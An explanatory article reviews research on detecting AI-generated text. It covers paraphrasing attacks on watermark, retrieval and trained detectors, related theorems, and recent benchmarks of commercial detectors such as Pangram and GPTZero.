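To test detectors in practice, Sadasivan and colleagues had language models paraphrase AI-generated text and measured how much of it the detectors still caught. Their figures differ between versions of the paper and within the latest preprint, where DetectGPT's AUROC after paraphrasing is 25.2% in the introduction but 59.8% in the main text. The figures below come from the main text and appendices of that preprint.

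### The original experiments

Sadasivan and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from the XSum dataset. They gave a language model roughly the first 300 tokens of each article, and it generated about 300 more. The article's own next 300 tokens served as the human passage, giving 1,000 passages of each kind. The models were GPT-2 Medium, from 2019, and two of Meta's OPT models, from 2022. All are small by current standards, and none was tuned for chat.

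The watermark and retrieval detectors faced stronger attacks, in which DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, or Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat rewrote whole passages for up to five rounds. In the main tests of trained and zero-shot detectors, a much smaller model rewrote each sentence separately, so the results can't be used to rank the four kinds of detector.

| Detector | Measure | Before | After one paraphrase | After five rounds |
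|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | TPR at 1% FPR | 99.8% | 80.7% (DIPPER), 54.6% (LLaMA-2) | below 20% |
| Retrieval | Detection accuracy | near 100% | near 100% | about 60% |
| DetectGPT | AUROC | 96.5% | 59.8% | not part of this test |
| OpenAI's larger GPT-2 detector | AUROC | 100% | 99.5% | not part of this test |

Paraphrasing GPT-2 news text only slightly weakened OpenAI's detector, lowering its TPR at 1% FPR from 100% to 92.5%. Its AUROC stayed at 98% even against an attacker who could see its scores. It did worse on other text. For passages from one of the OPT models, the TPR fell from 96% to 48%. On a set of web articles called Kafkai, the AUROC fell from 86% to 63%, and even before paraphrasing, the detector caught under 1% of the AI texts at a 1% FPR.

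DetectGPT failed on text that another detector could still separate from human writing, so these failures are not evidence that the total variation distance (TV) had become small. Catching 92.5% of the paraphrased GPT-2 passages at a 1% FPR requires a TV of about 0.91 or more. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect that the training data of trained detectors may have included the same human articles, in which case 0.91 would be too high for new articles.

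The simplest zero-shot detector flags text to which a language model assigns high probability. Its AUROC fell from 88% to 17% after paraphrasing, which means it usually ranked the paraphrases as more human than the human passages. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a likely cause in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*: paraphrasing can replace a highly probable word with a less probable one of similar meaning. A detector that flagged improbable text would have had an AUROC of 83% on the same passages, but it would miss unparaphrased AI text.

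### How much meaning the paraphrases kept

Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that their attack "only slightly degrades text quality in many cases". They asked crowd workers to compare paraphrases of 20 watermarked passages with the originals on a five-point scale. A paraphrase could score 4 with minor factual differences from the original and 3 with significant ones.

| Round | DIPPER: ratings of 4 or 5 for preserved content | LLaMA-2: ratings of 4 or 5 for preserved content |
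|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 92% |
| 2 | 77% | 85% |
| 3 | 63% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 78% |
| 5 | 61% | 80% |

Each figure is based on about 60 ratings, so the differences between rounds may be noise. But across all rounds, raters reported significant changes in content in about 30% of DIPPER's ratings, which is hard to call slight. In round five, 17.5% of its ratings were a 2, meaning most of the information was lost. Grammar scored better, with 89% of ratings at 4 or 5.

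Paraphrasing can seriously change a passage's meaning. In one of the paper's examples, surgeons remove a patient's appendix in the original but a large primary cancer and five smaller growths in the paraphrase.

Sadasivan and colleagues also ran a question-answering test on 200 passages, in which a model's accuracy stayed at 95.5% or above after five rounds of paraphrasing. The test was lenient because the model received the correct answer and reported whether its own answer matched. A model inclined to agree would score well even on a damaged passage.

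Someone posting spam may not care about such errors, but a student would have to check the paraphrase against the original. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that how much loss of quality is acceptable depends on the use, and they expected better paraphrasers to lose less. Current models seem likely to do so, which makes the quality objection weaker now than in 2023.

### Retrieval databases and longer watermarked texts

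In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about existing detectors in the same month as Sadasivan et al. They proposed retrieval as a defence and hoped companies would combine it with watermarks and trained classifiers.

Retrieval works almost as well after one round of paraphrasing, but noticeably worse after five. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a failed match could mean either that the paraphrase lost the original meaning or that the search missed a faithful paraphrase. The human ratings suggest that lost meaning explains some of the failures, though the ratings cover different passages.

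Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their watermark on longer texts and at a much stricter false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, their detector needed about 800 tokens to find the watermark after heavy human paraphrasing. Paraphrases tend to retain short runs of words from the original, and these runs carry part of the watermark.

This result is compatible with the failures at 300 tokens. The excess of green tokens, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the text's length. If 800 tokens give the 4.3 standard deviations needed for an FPR of 1 in 100,000, then 300 tokens give about 2.6. An FPR of 1% requires 2.3, so at that rate the detector would catch roughly 60% of 300-token passages, within the range that Sadasivan and colleagues found after one machine paraphrase.

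Five rounds of paraphrasing leave a weaker signal. A TPR below 20% at 300 tokens implies an average excess of less than 1.5 standard deviations. Reaching a 90% TPR at the same FPR would then take at least about 1,800 tokens, assuming that paraphrasing weakens the watermark equally in every passage.

Watermark detection also works only on text that has a watermark. Guo and colleagues cite 2025 tests that found no statistically significant sign of one in popular public models. Detectors can err in the other direction too, because spoofing can make human writing look watermarked.

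### Theorems about repeated rewriting

In *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text*, Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) studied whether repeated rewriting can bring AI text close to a particular person's writing. They cite a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhang and others that no watermark can resist every attacker, assuming the attacker can judge a text's quality and small random changes eventually reach the other acceptable versions.

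Their own theorem, from August 2026, concerns a procedure that starts with an AI-written answer and a fixed set of acceptable phrasings for each sentence. At each step, the procedure picks a sentence at random and proposes a replacement from its set, favoring phrasings to which a scoring model assigns higher probability. A parameter β sets the strength of that preference. Over many steps, the starting text matters less and less, and the distribution of rewritten texts approaches a target that depends on β.

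In the simplest case, the answer has n sentences that do not affect one another's scores, and the process accepts a share τ of the proposed changes. After k steps,

TV from the target ≤ n · exp(−τk/n).

For an essay of 25 sentences, about 160 steps bring the total variation distance below 0.05 if the process accepts every change. If it accepts one change in ten, about 1,600 steps are enough.

The result applies to human writing only if the target distribution is that of human writing. Ponde and colleagues assume that one value of β describes a person's writing on every topic, and they estimate it from writing samples with an error that shrinks as the square root of the number of samples grows. This assumption is strong because it lets the person differ from the scoring model only in how much they favour probable phrasings. If it is false, the rewritten text approaches some other distribution,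 which a detector might learn to recognise. Ponde and colleagues also prove results for a rewriting rule learned directly from human examples, without the shared β.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of phrasings preserves meaning and quality, and that the order of sentences is fixed. It compares human and AI answers with the same content, so it doesn't limit detectors that use the writer's choice of content.

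### Detection of plain text from recent models

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with versions written by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The average passage length ranged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to nearly 1,000 for novel excerpts. Pangram, a commercial trained detector, had an AUROC above 99.7% for every genre and model. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, had AUROCs of 96% or more.

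Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. On short ones, its error rates were mostly below 1%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, although it missed 2% of one model's restaurant reviews. Jabarian and Imas chose some of the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors, which makes all the detectors look more accurate than they are.

They also tested an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2 output, the same kind of detector that had resisted paraphrasing best in the original experiments. Its AUROC ranged from 40% to 78%. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's research brief on the study (2025), open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text.

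Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of the commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages imitating each author, then wrote others on the same topics from a basic prompt.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
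|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

No errors in 495 passages is still compatible with a true false positive rate of about 0.6%. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) narrowed this uncertainty in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, a much larger test with 36,427 documents averaging about 750 words. They compared Pangram with general-purpose language models simply asked to judge each document. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one.

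One author works for Pangram's maker. Most of the documents were public, so the detectors may have seen some in training. This probably explains little of the result, because accuracy on 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the other fiction.

### Whether newer models are harder to detect

The best detectors have kept up with newer models on undisguised text, although Sadasivan et al. predicted in 2023 that even the best possible detector would get worse as models improved. A TPR of 97% with an FPR near zero requires a TV of about 0.97 between the human and AI collections that Desai and colleagues tested. Human and AI documents in a benchmark can differ in topic or format, so this figure may not apply to a single assignment.

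*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller check, prompted by the suspicion that newer models would be harder to detect. Pangram and GPTZero flagged every AI text and none of the 200 human-written ones.

Desai and colleagues also provide evidence that doesn't require a sample of human text. They gave models from 11 labs the same writing tasks and asked other models to name the lab behind each text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If it is that accurate for each of two labs, the total variation (TV) distance between those labs' outputs is at least 0.96. The two labs' distances from any one human distribution must then add up to at least 0.96, so at least one of them is 0.48 or more. On these tasks, the leading models had not all converged on human writing.

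Language models have also become better detectors as they have improved. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy at identifying who wrote the text rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026. Sadasivan and colleagues considered how progress would change the writing but not its effect on practical detectors. A detector that nobody updates can still fall behind, as the classifier trained on GPT-2 did.

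### Disguised, edited and short texts

A single pass through DIPPER no longer reliably hides AI text from detectors. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested it against nine detectors, using AI text from older models. Paraphrasing raised AUROC for five of them, but all nine caught fewer AI texts at a 1% FPR. For Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares two language models, AUROC rose from 85% to 94% while the TPR fell from 74% to 68%.

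Shill and Nandi attribute the higher AUROC to traces that DIPPER leaves in the text. When they paraphrased the human texts as well, no detector's AUROC rose significantly. Some detectors may therefore score a person's own writing as more machine-like after it has been run through a paraphraser.

Rewriting is much more effective at evading detectors when it is designed to do so. Shill and Nandi cite a 2026 experiment by Ranganath and Ramesh in which a model trained for evasion reduced detectors' average true positive rate to 0.1% at a 1% false positive rate.

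Results for commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to avoid detection, vary widely. Jabarian and Imas found that one humanizer helped text evade GPTZero and Originality.ai but had little effect on Pangram. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero both missed more than 96% of texts rewritten by another. Pangram's earlier success therefore doesn't show that it resists humanizers in general. Jabarian and Imas expected detectors and evasion tools to keep changing in response to each other.

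Imitating an author is less effective, but it does help scientific writing evade detection. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors missed 24% to 29% of imitated scientific passages, compared with 1% to 5% of imitated fiction. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote.

People can also be good detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* that experience with the chatbot helps readers recognise its writing. Jabarian and Imas accept that experts can do this but doubt they could screen the volume of text involved.

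*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after a language model had lightly edited them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the school's or journal's rules on AI editing. The paper also interprets flags on 9% to 15% of original abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as evidence of a high false positive rate, but some of their authors may have used AI.

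The detectors also disagree more on published articles than one would expect from their benchmark scores. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares them on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. GPTZero classified 108 of those 500 as human. At least one detector was wrong about each of these 108 articles, unless the two classify partly AI-written text differently.

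Short texts remain difficult for some detectors. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, the TPR of Fast-DetectGPT, a quicker version of DetectGPT, fell from 72% to 32% at a 1% FPR. RADAR, a trained detector, wrongly flagged 61% of the human texts at that length, while Binoculars stayed stable.

A low error rate per document can also add up when one person submits several documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low FPRs for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates per applicant. If each essay had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, an applicant with five essays would have about a 0.5% chance of at least one. Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use raises the risk further. For GPTZero, counting them and also accepting less confident verdicts increased the FPR per essay about tenfold.
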